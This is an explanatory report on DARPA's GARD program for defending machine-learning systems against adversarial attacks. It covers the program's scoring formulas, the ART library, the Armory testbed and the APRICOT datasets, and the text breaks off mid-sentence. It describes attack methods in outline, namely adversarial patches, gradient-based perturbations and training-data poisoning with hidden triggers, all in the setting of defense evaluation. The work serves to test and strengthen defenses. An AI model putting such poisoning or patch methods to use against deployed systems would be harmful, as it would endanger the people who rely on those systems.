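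Methods that only detect attacks did not qualify either. DARPA considered detection a useful part of a defense, because a system that notices an attack can take countermeasures, such as refusing further input. But detection alone is not enough, because a car whose software concludes that someone has tampered with a road sign still has to decide whether to stop.

### Managers, teams and money

Hava Siegelmann ran the program when it began. In DARPA's launch announcement of February 6, 2019, she compared the defenses she wanted to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better the next time. DARPA also quoted her as saying that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived."

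By December 2021, Bruce Draper, a computer science professor at Colorado State University, was speaking for GARD, and DARPA (2021) quoted him on the public release of the program's evaluation tools. The following May, the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) named him as project lead in *GARD* (2022). The program's manager may have changed again, but this is poorly documented. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) attributes a description of GARD to Alvaro Velasquez, another DARPA program manager, but doesn't call him its manager. The article also misdates the program's announcement to January 2022.

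Draper expected less from a defense than Siegelmann did. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, he said he did not think anyone could create a single defense that would work perfectly forever. He hoped instead for a set of shared tools that would let developers quickly get new defenses as new attacks appeared.

He said the program had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the research on defenses, he said, while companies such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six did most of the work on testing. (MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.) DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*, lists five organizations that produced its public tools, data and training materials: Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. DARPA had planned to make several awards for theory and defenses but only one for the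 testbed.

One of the defense teams came from Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology, with Intel as the prime contractor. The team planned to spend the first phase on object detection, the task of finding and labeling the things in a picture. It planned to use coherence in space, time and meaning. For example, a detector might flag a stop sign that turned into a toaster from one video frame to the next.

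Little information about GARD's cost is public. In 2019 DARPA had not decided how much each award would be worth, and Intel described its contract only as "multimillion-dollar." DefenseScoop, drawing on budget justification documents, reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in fiscal 2025, because the program was ending. These figures are requests, so they don't show what DARPA spent in those years or over the whole program.

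The end date fits the original schedule. DARPA had told bidders to assume work would start on December 1, 2019. Forty-eight months later was the end of November 2023, two months into fiscal 2024.

### The two scores

DARPA wanted to know how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defense could recover, and whether it recovered more than existing defenses did. Both scores use four measurements of accuracy:

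- $N$ is the accuracy with no attack and no defense.
- $P$ is the accuracy under attack with no defense.
- $B$ is the accuracy under attack with the baseline defense.
- $M$ is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

These meanings are inferred from DARPA's formulas and the descriptions it gave with them. For instance, DARPA called $N-P$ the effectiveness of the attack and $M-P$ the effectiveness of the new defense, and it considered a defense perfect when $M=N$.

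The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers:

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}.$$

A score of 0 means the defense has no effect, and a score of 1 means the defended system performs as well under attack as the undefended system does without an attack. The score is negative if the defense makes performance worse.

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the accuracy recovered by the new defense with the accuracy recovered by the baseline:

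$$\mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

If the baseline recovers some accuracy, a DIBD above 1 means the new defense beats it. DARPA suggested the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues as a baseline.

In an invented example, a classifier gets 90% of its inputs right when nobody attacks and 10% under attack. The baseline defense raises this to 40% and a new defense to 50%. So $N=0.90$, $P=0.10$, $B=0.40$ and $M=0.50$, and the scores are

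$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{0.50-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.50, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{0.50-0.10}{0.40-0.10} \approx 1.33.$$

The new defense recovers half of what the attack took away, and a third more than the baseline does.

DARPA warned that DFOM would depend partly on how hard a scenario is to defend. It thought DIBD would be better for comparing results across scenarios, because the baseline would face the same difficulty as the new defense. This is true only if the baseline suits each scenario about equally well. Suppose a second scenario has the same values of $N$, $P$ and $M$, but the baseline reaches only 12% because it was built for a different kind of attack. The new defense still recovers half of the lost accuracy, but its DIBD rises from 1.33 to 20. DARPA had reason to expect such differences, because it had pointed out that adversarial training protects only against the kind of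 change chosen in advance.

Scores also vary with the inputs the tester happens to draw, so DARPA asked for the whole spread of results, for example as a histogram, and said the targets had to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. That phrase could mean that nine in ten samples have to reach the target, which would be strict, or, in the usual statistical sense, that only the best tenth have to, which would be lenient.

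Neither formula includes the defended system's accuracy when nobody attacks, although adversarial training is known to lower it. A drop in that accuracy counts only indirectly, by limiting how high $M$ can go.

Besides these two numbers, DARPA planned to consider a defense's false alarms and missed attacks, the computation needed for training and for daily use, and the energy consumed. A defense could meet its target and still need too much computing power to be practical. For attacks, DARPA wanted to know how many queries or poisoned samples each required.

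### Could a defense reach the targets?

DARPA set the following minimum scores for each phase. The last two columns, which are not DARPA's, show the largest share of the lost accuracy that the baseline can recover before the DIBD target becomes impossible.

| Phase | DFOM, all data types | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video | Baseline must recover less than (images) | Baseline must recover less than (sound and video) |
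|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 | 33% | 1% |

The calculation takes one step. Let $b$ be the share of the lost accuracy that the baseline recovers:

$$b = \frac{B-P}{N-P}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{\mathrm{DFOM}}{b}.$$

If a defended system under attack cannot do better than the undefended system does without an attack, $M$ is at most $N$, DFOM is at most 1, and DIBD is at most $1/b$. A DIBD above 3 then requires $b$ to be below one third, and a DIBD above 100 requires it to be below one hundredth.

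In the invented example the baseline recovers 0.30 of the 0.80 lost, or 37.5%. The new defense, with scores of 0.50 and 1.33, just passes Phase 1. To pass Phase 2, it would need more than 70% accuracy under attack. To get a DIBD above 3 in Phase 3, it would need

$$M > 0.10 + 3 \times 0.30 = 1.00,$$

which is more than 100% accuracy. No defense could reach that target, however good it was.

The same problem arises with published results. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack described earlier. If an undefended network got almost none right under that attack, a new defense with 100% accuracy would have a DIBD of about $1/0.458$, or 2.2, which is below the Phase 3 target of 3 for images. GARD's larger images and physical attacks might well have been harder for the baseline, but a DIBD of 3 would then have been possible only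 because the baseline was weak.

For sound and video, the final target is stranger, because a few clips in the baseline's result can decide whether a new defense meets it. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 audio clips right without an attack and 100 under attack, a defense can score above 100 only if the baseline recovers fewer than eight of the 800 lost clips. If the baseline recovers five and a new defense recovers 770, the DIBD is 154. If the baseline recovers ten, the DIBD is only 77 and the new defense fails, although it has performed exactly as before. If the baseline recovers none, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

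DARPA may have chosen such high numbers because it expected the baselines for sound and video to be nearly useless. It noted that there was far less research on attacks on audio systems than on image classifiers, and that most video tools applied still-image methods to successive frames. If the baselines were that weak, a DIBD of 100 would be possible, but the score would reflect the state of the field in 2019 more than how well the new defense works.

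The DFOM targets do not have this flaw, but the last one is very hard to meet. With $N=0.90$ and $P=0.10$, a DFOM above 0.95 requires more than 86% accuracy under attack. A defense that lowered ordinary accuracy from 90% to 86% would miss the target even if no attack worked. By comparison, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy, again assuming that an undefended network got almost nothing right.

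### What a weak attack does to the scores

Besides the two main scores, DARPA defined an auxiliary measure, $N-M$, which it called Net Defense Effectiveness. It is the accuracy still lost with the defense in place, so despite the name, a lower number is better. DARPA warned that someone could game the measure by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense.

Suppose a weak attack lowers an undefended system's accuracy from 90% to 88%, and the defense has no effect. $N-M$ is then only 0.02, which makes a useless defense look nearly perfect. The DFOM score, however, is 0 because $M$ equals $P$.

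But DFOM and DIBD have a similar weakness, and DARPA attached no warning to them. An attack may work well on the undefended system and fail on the defended one because of gradient masking. $P$ is then low, as it should be, while $M$ is too high. In the invented example, suppose that someone designs an adaptive attack for the new defense, and its accuracy falls from 50% to 14%. The other three numbers stay the same. The scores become

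$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.05, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{0.14-0.10}{0.40-0.10} \approx 0.13.$$

A defense that had passed Phase 1 now recovers only 13% as much accuracy as the baseline. Drops of this size were realistic, because k-Winners-Take-All had lost more when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested it.

Accuracy under a given attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so with the other measurements fixed, DFOM and DIBD are upper bounds too. Neither score could therefore guarantee robustness, despite the program's name. DARPA did ask the theory teams for performance bounds that depend on the scenario and the available resources, but its numerical targets used measured accuracy.

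DARPA wanted scores "for a given attack" and intended to reward defenses that withstood a greater variety of attacks, but it gave no rule for combining the results of several attacks input by input. Because different attacks may succeed on different inputs, even a defense's lowest score could overstate its robustness.

Later public descriptions of GARD, including DARPA's program page and DOT&E's 2022 summary, omit the two scores. Neither of these sources reports whether any team met a target. In 2024 Turek said GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses, but DefenseScoop quoted no measurements from him to support this. DARPA may still have used DFOM and DIBD in its internal reviews.

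## How do the Armory testbed and the attack library work?

GARD released testing software with two main parts. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defenses, and Armory, a testbed by Two Six Technologies, uses them to run complete tests. In his interview with the Open Source Initiative, Bruce Draper described ART as tools for people who build AI systems and Armory as tools for people who test them.

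### ART, the library

IBM researchers started ART before GARD existed. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes ART as a Python library that works with models built in different software frameworks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Each framework has its own commands, so someone with 20 attacks and models from 5 frameworks might otherwise have to write 100 versions of the attack code. ART puts a wrapper around each model so that the same commands work on all of them, which means 20 attacks and 5 wrappers are enough.

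The basic wrapper has one method that returns the model's predictions and one that trains the model. Black-box attacks need only the predictions, so for these a tester can wrap any Python function that returns them. White-box attacks also need gradients. In each round of PGD, for example, the attack code calls the wrapper, which uses the underlying framework to compute the gradient of the loss. The wrapper can also include defenses that clean up the input, as a list of steps to apply before the model runs.

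Version 1.0.0 of the library had 18 evasion attacks, including PGD and the adversarial patch, as well as tools for averaging over a defense's randomness and for finding poisoned training data. Its defenses included adversarial training, JPEG compression, thermometer encoding and a version of PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues had successfully attacked the last three in 2018, so a defense's inclusion in the library doesn't mean that it works.

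*advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) presented a library similar to ART, with attacks, defenses and training methods for PyTorch only.

GARD's contribution to ART is harder to identify. DARPA (2021) said vaguely that the program was "working to mature the library" by adding datasets, evaluation methods and "entire processes." Draper said that university partners had developed most of the algorithms GARD was providing through ART. ART certainly needed extending, because the wrappers in version 1.0.0 were for classifiers, while Armory also needed to attack object detectors and speech recognizers. But it is unclear from these sources which code GARD paid for and which IBM and others would have written anyway. ART also covers attacks that copy a model or reveal its training data, although GARD's call for proposals had excluded privacy attacks.

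The LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, hosts ART, according to the copy of Armory's introductory documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. The foundation is separate from both IBM and DARPA, and ART's license lets anyone reuse and change the code.

### One Armory run from start to finish

A tester controls Armory with a configuration file, a text file that specifies the parts of a test. A typical run, as Two Six describes it in Armory's *Getting Started* and related documentation, goes as follows:

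1. The tester chooses or writes a configuration file and starts the run with a single command, `armory run`, followed by the file's name.
2. Armory starts a container, a package that holds the test software along with the other programs it depends on. The container can run on the tester's own computer or in the cloud.
3. Armory loads the dataset and the model, downloading them if necessary. The model can be one that comes with Armory or the tester's own.
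4. It adds the defense, if the file specifies one.
5. The attack code searches for altered inputs that fool the model.
6. Armory computes the metrics, usually for both the unaltered and the altered inputs.
7. It saves the results in an output folder and removes the container.

Every attack and defense in Armory follows ART's format, so a tester can swap one for another by editing the configuration file. To compare two defenses under the same attack, the tester changes only the defense section. Testers can also place "probes" inside a model to record intermediate values, which may help them see why an attack failed.

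The container matters because the same code can behave differently when the versions of the software it depends on change. A second tester who uses the same configuration file and container gets the same data, model and settings without rebuilding anything. The 2019 testing guide recommended a one-line command that runs a defense, and Armory extends that idea to the whole test.

### Taking one scenario apart

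In Armory's *Scenarios*, Two Six lists what the system in each scenario does, which data to use, what the attacker wants and is allowed to change, how to score the result, and which attacks and defenses to use for comparison.

One of the more elaborate scenarios tests object detection on city streets, using images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The detector has to draw a box around each object and label it, and the attacker tries to make the detector fail by placing a patch in the scene.

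Each image contains a plain green area, called a green screen, that marks where the patch goes. The attack fills this area with a pattern, then repeatedly tests it on the detector and adjusts it, much as PGD adjusts a picture. The green screen fixes the patch's position and size, which makes results for different defenses easier to compare, but the attacker can still compute a new pattern for each defense. In the test images, the patch covers at most 1% of the picture. At 800 by 600 pixels, that limit is 4,800 pixels, or a square about 69 pixels wide.

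Each image comes with lighting data that Armory uses to adjust the patch's colors, so that the pattern doesn't look unnaturally bright in a shady street. As a simplified example, if shade halves the brightness, a pixel value of 200 in the pattern becomes 100 in the image. The attacker has to find a pattern that still works after this adjustment.

The images can also include depth, the distance from the camera to each point. In the version that uses both color and depth, the attacker alters both. One baseline attack in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* has a depth setting of three meters, apparently the most it may change any distance. A flat printed sheet could not change the measured distances this way on its own, so a real attacker would also have to interfere with the depth sensor or build an object of the right shape.

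The scenario has five metrics because a detector can fail in several ways. Three of them divide up the real objects: the detector labels each one correctly (true positive), gives it the wrong label (misclassification) or misses it (disappearance). The fourth counts hallucinations, boxes drawn where there is no such object. In an invented example, a street scene contains ten real objects, and an attacker tries two patches:

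| Metric (invented example) | No patch | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Misclassification rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Disappearance rate | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Hallucinations per image | 2 | 20 | 2 |

Patch A might make a car brake for things that aren't there, while patch B might make it drive into something it hasn't seen.

The fifth metric, mean average precision (mAP), combines these failures into one number. In its simplest form, the tester takes one class of object, ranks the detector's boxes by confidence, and notes at each correct box what share of the boxes so far were correct. Suppose there are two real cars and the ranked boxes are correct, wrong, correct. The average precision is

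$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.83.$$

If a patch adds two false cars at the top of the ranking, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{5}\right) \approx 0.37,$$

although the detector still finds both real cars. Averaging over all classes gives the mAP. A low value shows that something has gone wrong but not what, so the other four metrics are needed to interpret it.

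The baseline defense is JPEG compression, which is a weak choice. Athalye and colleagues had already shown how to get attacks past it, and because compression mostly removes fine detail, it is unlikely to do much against a bold patch. Armory's other evasion scenarios mostly use compression too, including MP3 for speech. A new defense that beats a compression baseline may still not be very good. DARPA had originally suggested adversarial training as a baseline.

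The test set is also small. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* lists 31 images for development and 30 for testing, so a few unusual scenes can noticeably change a score.

### Overhead images, speech and video

Other scenarios use overhead images. The simplest is classifying scenes from RESISC-45, a public dataset with 45 classes of 700 images each. An early version of Armory's documentation described the system under test as running in real time, with a human operator monitoring it either passively or not at all. One detection task uses the xView dataset, which has 62 object classes, and another uses overhead scenes from CARLA.

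Another overhead scenario, So2Sat, combines radar and optical images to classify an area into one of 17 local climate zones. The attacker may alter only the radar or only the optical data, so the scenario can show whether a second sensor protects the system when someone tampers with the first. DARPA had planned to study this question in the last phase of the program.

Armory has two speech scenarios, one for identifying speakers and one for transcribing what they say. An attacker on the transcription system may want any wrong transcript, a particular one, or one that reverses the meaning. Changing "the bridge is safe" to "the bridge is not safe" adds one word to a four-word sentence, so the word error rate is only 25%, although the error could be dangerous. Armory therefore also measures entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. In some versions of the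 test, the sound also reaches the system along a second path, as an echo would.

The video scenarios include recognizing 101 kinds of human action and following pedestrians through a simulated street. In the pedestrian tests, the patch must keep the same pattern in every frame, as a real poster would.

A tracker following several people at once can detect everyone but still mix up who is who. The main score is therefore roughly the geometric mean of two accuracies, one for detecting people and one for keeping their identities straight. If a patch leaves detection accuracy at 81% but lowers identity accuracy to 25%, the score is $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.25} = 0.45$.

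### Poisoning and the perfect filter

In the poisoning scenarios, Armory alters some of the training data, trains a model on the result, and tests the model. The simplest attack, which resembles Gu and colleagues' yellow Post-it note attack, adds a trigger to pictures of one class (the source class) and labels them as another (the target class). For speech commands, the trigger can be a whistle or a clap.

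Other attacks leave the labels correct, so a person checking them would find no errors. In one of these, Witches' Brew, the attacker slightly alters training pictures so that the model later misclassifies a few pictures chosen in advance, even though those pictures contain no trigger.

Armory's *Poisoning* (2022) defines four main metrics. Two measure accuracy on clean test pictures, one across all classes and one for the source class alone. The third is overall accuracy when the source-class pictures carry the trigger, and the fourth is the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to the target class. A successful attack scores high on all four, because the attacker wants a model that seems to work well.

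Many defenses against poisoning are filters that remove suspicious examples before training. As a benchmark for how well any filter could do, Armory includes a "perfect filter," which removes every poisoned example and nothing else. No real defense could do this, because a defender does not know which examples are poisoned, so Two Six put the perfect filter in the scenario's code, which has that information.

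The perfect filter can serve as a reference point for real filters, and a "random filter" can serve as one at the other end of the scale. The following numbers are invented:

| Filter (invented example) | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 95% |
| Random | 89% | 94% |
| Filter under test | 84% | 30% |
| Perfect | 91% | 2% |

The filter under test lowers the attack's success rate by 65 percentage points out of a possible 93, so it is finding much of the poison. It also lowers ordinary accuracy by seven points. The perfect filter does not, so the real filter is probably throwing away too many good examples. Without the perfect filter's row, a tester could not tell whether the loss was avoidable.

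A filter may also discard mainly unusual pictures, for example stop signs covered in snow. GARD's poisoning group devised a measure for this, which it called Filter Bias. Armory splits each class into two groups, roughly the typical and the unusual examples, and subtracts the share removed from one group from the share removed from the other. If the filter removes 20 of 400 typical pictures and 30 of 100 unusual ones, the difference is

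$$\frac{20}{400}-\frac{30}{100} = -0.25.$$

A value near zero means the filter treats both groups about equally. A companion measure, Model Bias, makes the same comparison for correct classifications.

### From printed patches to green screens

Physical attacks are hard to test because somebody has to print the patches and photograph them. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) provides photographs of printed patches that others can reuse. The MITRE team designed 60 patches to make object detectors detect objects that weren't there. They made one round and one square patch for each combination of three detectors and ten target labels, such as "apple" or "person."

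They printed the patches about ten inches wide on matte card. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 pictures of the patches in public places, at different distances and angles. A patch typically filled about 2% of the picture. The pictures were taken before the December 2019 start date that DARPA had given bidders, and the paper does not mention DARPA funding, but DARPA later released the dataset as part of GARD's tools.

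The team also pasted the same patches digitally into other photographs. The table shows how often each detector detected something at a patch designed to attack it.

| Detector | Intended label, digital | Intended label, printed | Any label, digital | Any label, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

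Printing and photographing the patches seems to have made them much weaker, but part of the difference comes from their size. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, far more than most of the printed ones. Among patches that filled less than 10%, those for Faster R-CNN produced the intended label in 7% of the digital pictures and 15% of the printed ones. The "any label" rates still fell, from 80% to 41% for that detector, but the printed patches in this group were probably still smaller on average. The "any label" results may also include ordinary mistakes about brightly colored cards, since the detectors often labeled the square ones "kite."

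APRICOT is useful for testing whether a defense can find printed patches in realistic photographs. *Segment and Complete* (2021), a later paper on such a defense, comes with a version of the dataset that marks the exact pixels of every patch, whereas the original had only boxes.

But the photographs cannot change in response to a defense. A filter that removes bright, busy patterns would score well on APRICOT, even though an attacker who knew about it could design a duller patch. Braunegg and colleagues' own results show how this might happen. They trained a detector to find patches, and it reached an average precision of 0.943 on APRICOT. A detector trained on patches of random noise reached 0.936, so the first one may have learned mostly to find colorful squares and circles. The team acknowledged that an attacker with full knowledge of such a detector could probably evade it.

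There are also no photographs of the same scenes without a patch, so a tester cannot measure how well a detector performs on those scenes without an attack.

Dynamic APRICOT, the successor to APRICOT, replaces the printed patches with green screens. Its 1,215 images cover 15 scenes, each with three shapes of green screen at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. For each new defense, a tester can compute a new patch, adjust its colors to the scene and insert it without printing anything. Testers can therefore run adaptive attacks, whereas APRICOT only let them replay old ones.

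Dynamic APRICOT, the successor to APRICOT, trades away some realism. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) explains that the dataset's scenes come from the CARLA simulator and that the color adjustment is an estimate that leaves visible flaws. Dynamic APRICOT also cannot wrap a pattern around a solid object such as a car. DARPA's 2021 announcement said that APRICOT "lets users project things in 3D," but APRICOT is a set of finished photographs, and the description overstates what even Dynamic APRICOT can do.

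Liu and colleagues, from Intel and MITRE, worked under GARD on a tool that puts an adversarial patch into the simulated world before the camera records it. The simulator then applies shadows and reflections to the patch as it does to everything else. In one demonstration, a defense removed a patch by blanking out the unmoving background of a video, but failed when the camera moved slightly. Restaging a real street scene with only that difference would be laborious, but in the simulator it takes a small change to a configuration file. The paper demonstrates such cases with single examples and leaves large studies of how well the attacks work for later.

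Real-world experiments are the most accurate but too expensive to run on a large scale, as *REAP* (Hingun, 2023) notes, so simulation is a compromise.

### What Armory left to its users

Libraries such as AdverTorch supply the code for attacks and defenses, but a tester still has to put together the rest of the experiment. Armory added complete, repeatable tests, many of them for tasks beyond the small-image classification that had dominated earlier work. For image classification and speaker identification, its recommended metrics also include how much computing the attack and the defense each require, as DARPA had requested. The five metrics for the CARLA street scenario don't include this measure.

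Using Armory correctly still took care. Its own documentation called the configuration format for poisoning "complex and disorganized." For example, the setting `fraction_poisoned` means a share of the source class in the simplest backdoor attack, but a share of the entire dataset in Witches' Brew. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures in ten equal classes, so someone who compared the two attacks at a setting of 0.1 would poison 500 pictures in the first and 5,000 in the second.

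At least one formula in the documentation is wrong as printed. The score for how evenly a filter's false alarms are spread across classes is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but its formula is $e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$, where the exponent measures how much two distributions differ. That exponent is never negative, so the score cannot be less than 1. A minus sign in the exponent would give the intended range.

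The hardest job left to testers was designing adaptive attacks, which exploit a particular defense. A configuration file has a field for the attacker's knowledge, but setting it to "white" does not make a standard attack adaptive. The tester still has to write the adaptive attack and add its code to Armory.

Even the code for the baseline JPEG defense did not provide the gradient that some attacks need, so Two Six gave no defended results for one of the two baseline attacks in the color-only version of the CARLA street scenario. Athalye and colleagues had devised BPDA for such cases, but a tester would have had to work out how to apply it to get the missing result.

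## What did GARD's evaluations show, and what was held back from the defenders?

GARD appears to have run eight rounds of evaluation, most with new tasks or new attacks. The results Two Six posted with Armory cover undefended systems and simple baseline defenses on many of these tests, but don't include the defense teams' own scores. The teams knew most of each test in advance. The evaluators probably held back only the test images and some of the triggers for poisoned data.

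### Eight rounds in four years

DARPA planned to evaluate the teams twice a year, with a main evaluation toward the end of each phase and a less formal one near the middle. Two Six's release notes for Armory, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, fit that plan. They mention evaluations 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The version for the eighth came out in October 2023, about a month before the program's 48 months ended.

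The table combines the release notes with the configuration files in a copy of Armory. The rows for evaluations 2 and 4 are guesses based on what Two Six added between the releases for the other rounds.

| Evaluation | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Classifying overhead images, speakers and human actions; poisoned pictures of road signs |
| 2 (inferred) | Detecting objects, including in APRICOT's photographs; transcribing speech; combining radar with optical images |
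| 3 | Dynamic APRICOT, with its green screens; poisoned overhead images |
| 4 (inferred) | CARLA street scenes in color and depth; following one pedestrian |
| 5 | Patches that alter depth as well as color; Witches' Brew poisoning; false transcripts that reverse the meaning |
| 6 | CARLA scenes from above; following several pedestrians; poisoned speech commands; Sleeper Agent poisoning |
| 7 | Poisoned object detectors; new overhead scenes, with separate test sets for false and missed detections |
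| 8 | A more general patch attack and updates to earlier tests |

The tests became harder over time. The first systems gave one label to a whole picture or recording, while later ones had to find many objects or follow several people through a video. Dynamic APRICOT allowed adaptive attacks, unlike APRICOT. Sleeper Agent made poisoning harder to spot because its labels are correct and its trigger appears only after training, so a filter that looks for the trigger in the training data finds nothing.

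Some tests also varied the strength of the attack. In the sixth round's files for poisoned speech commands, the amount of poison increases in steps, apparently from 0% to 30%, so a tester could see at what level a defense failed.

DARPA had planned to save white-box attacks and combinations of different sensors for the last 18 months, but both seem to have come earlier. Two Six seems to have added the radar and optical test for the second round, and its description of the speaker identification test in Armory, last updated in June 2020, already includes white-box and adaptive attacks. GARD's defenses therefore probably did not go 30 months without facing an attacker who knew how they worked.

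The plan called for at least one test with physical objects in every phase, and GARD may have fallen short of that. APRICOT is the scenario that uses photographs of printed patches. In the later CARLA scenarios, software draws the patch into a simulated scene, so Two Six calls those attacks "physical-like." The evaluators may have run physical tests outside Armory, but none appear in its release notes.

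### What the teams knew in advance

DARPA had promised the defense teams "ample notice" of each scenario, and they could also learn a lot about the attacks. DARPA planned for the government to choose a set of published attacks at the start of the program and revise the set before each evaluation. The attack code was in ART or Armory, and Two Six put baseline settings in Armory's public configuration files. For the third round, it updated those files to match the evaluators' test plan. In a release note, Two Six also advised teams that needed an older version of ART to stay on an older version of Armory. The teams evidently worked with the same software as the public.

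A team could therefore rehearse much of a test before the official run. In at least some tests, though, it could not know exactly where a patch would appear, because the release for the third round let two of the patch attacks use a random position. The evaluators may also have changed other settings, but the release notes and configuration files would not show this.

The defenders also knew the model. For speaker identification, Two Six supplied two trained baseline models, but according to Armory's early documentation, teams could use a different model if their defense required it.

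If the evaluators held anything back, it was most likely data. In a holdout evaluation, testers use data or attacks that the builders of a defense did not see while developing it. APRICOT, Dynamic APRICOT and the CARLA datasets each have a development set and a test set. MITRE says APRICOT's development set is for validation and its test set is for reporting results. Dynamic APRICOT has 81 examples in its development set and 324 in its test set, according to Armory. Each example consists of three images, so the two sets account for all 1,215 images in the dataset.

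Two Six usually released the development data before the test data. It added Dynamic APRICOT's development set in version 0.13.0 and the test set in version 0.13.2. It followed the same order for the CARLA street scenes and for the overhead scenes in the sixth and seventh rounds. For poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and poisoned speech commands, it released the attacks first and added separate "test" triggers in later versions.

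This pattern suggests that the teams worked on the development data and were then tested on images and triggers they had not seen. It doesn't prove this, because the teams may have received the test data before it was published, or the evaluators may have used another set that they never released.

Once Two Six had released a test set, anyone could download it from a public server. Other scenarios used public datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and the UCF101 collection of action videos, whose test portions were available before GARD began. Unless the evaluators replaced that data, only self-restraint kept teams from tuning their defenses to it.

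The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was stricter in TrojAI, another US government program, which tested software for finding hidden triggers in trained models. According to NIST's *System Architecture*, teams submitted their software in a container, and NIST ran it on a "sequestered" dataset for the official score. A second server ran it on a small public dataset for debugging. Teams never received the sequestered data, so they could not tune their software directly to it, although they could still learn a little from each official score.

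### What a holdout catches and what it misses

Testing on held-out data exposes defenses that work only on the data their builders used. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a defense on the same 20 images, and each version would get 50% of images right under attack in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 71% on average, purely by luck. With 100 images, the best will average about 59%. In either case, the chosen version will average about 50% on new images.

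Holding back a trigger works the same way. Armory's trigger files include a copyright sign and a watermark for pictures, and a whistle, clapping, a car horn and a dog clicker for sound. A filter that has learned to recognize the copyright sign might remove every poisoned picture from the development data but miss a different trigger in the test.

But a holdout test won't reveal weaknesses that the attack doesn't exploit. If a defense masks its gradients, an attack that relies on those gradients will fail on new images just as it failed on the old ones. For example, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the ensemble diversity defense's accuracy from 48% to 0% by improving the attack. The original attack would probably have left accuracy at about 48% on new CIFAR-10 images too, so a holdout test would have seemed to confirm the defense's claimed robustness.

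A defense can therefore score the same on development and test data and still be easy to fool. Matching scores are evidence that its builders did not tune it too closely to the development images. The tester has to study the defense to find out how it performs against an attacker who has also studied it.

### Why the builder should not be the only tester

An independent tester can help even when the builders are careful. The researchers who developed asymmetrical adversarial training tested it carefully, but their attack was flawed. The attack's low success rate matched their expectations, so they had no reason to distrust it. Tramèr and colleagues, who had not designed the defense, found the mistake.

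The Pentagon also attributed the brittleness of existing defenses partly to "weak methods for testing and evaluation," according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop.

MITRE seems to have done at least some of the evaluation in GARD, since ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that Armory relied on datasets and scenarios from MITRE. MITRE researchers also worked on the simulation tool that Liu and colleagues described, alongside researchers from Intel, the prime contractor for one of the defense teams. This shows that the evaluators and the defense teams had some contact, but it doesn't mean that Intel saw any test data early.

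GARD's program manager, quoted by ExecutiveGov, wanted the program's researchers to get better at evaluating their own systems and to avoid common mistakes. That makes sense because an outside evaluator with many defenses to test has limited time for each one, while a developer can look for weaknesses every day.

Scores for GARD's own defenses should exist, because DARPA required the defense teams to deliver their test results and Two Six to deliver the results of testing the teams' work. These results were not necessarily published, however. The numbers that follow are for baselines, so they show how hard some of the tests were and how little compression helped, not how well GARD's defenses worked.

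### Dynamic APRICOT

In Dynamic APRICOT, the attacker wants a detector to mistake the patch for a particular object, so a high success rate is bad for the defender. The baseline defense is JPEG compression. Two Six tried two attacks. Masked PGD is PGD confined to the patch, and Robust DPatch is meant to make patches that still work when the image changes somewhat. The table gives the success rates from Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*.

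| Attack | Patch size | Success with no defense | Success with JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | All | 99% | 99% |
| Robust DPatch | All | 56% | 61% |
| Robust DPatch | Small | 51% | 60% |
| Robust DPatch | Medium | 61% | 65% |
| Robust DPatch | Large | 55% | 63% |

Two Six gives a sample size of 100 for each row. If those are 100 independent trials with 99 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 95% to almost 100%. This is enough to conclude that compression does not stop Masked PGD in this test.

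The rise from 56% to 61% is much weaker evidence. Treating the two results as separate samples of 100, the standard error of the difference is

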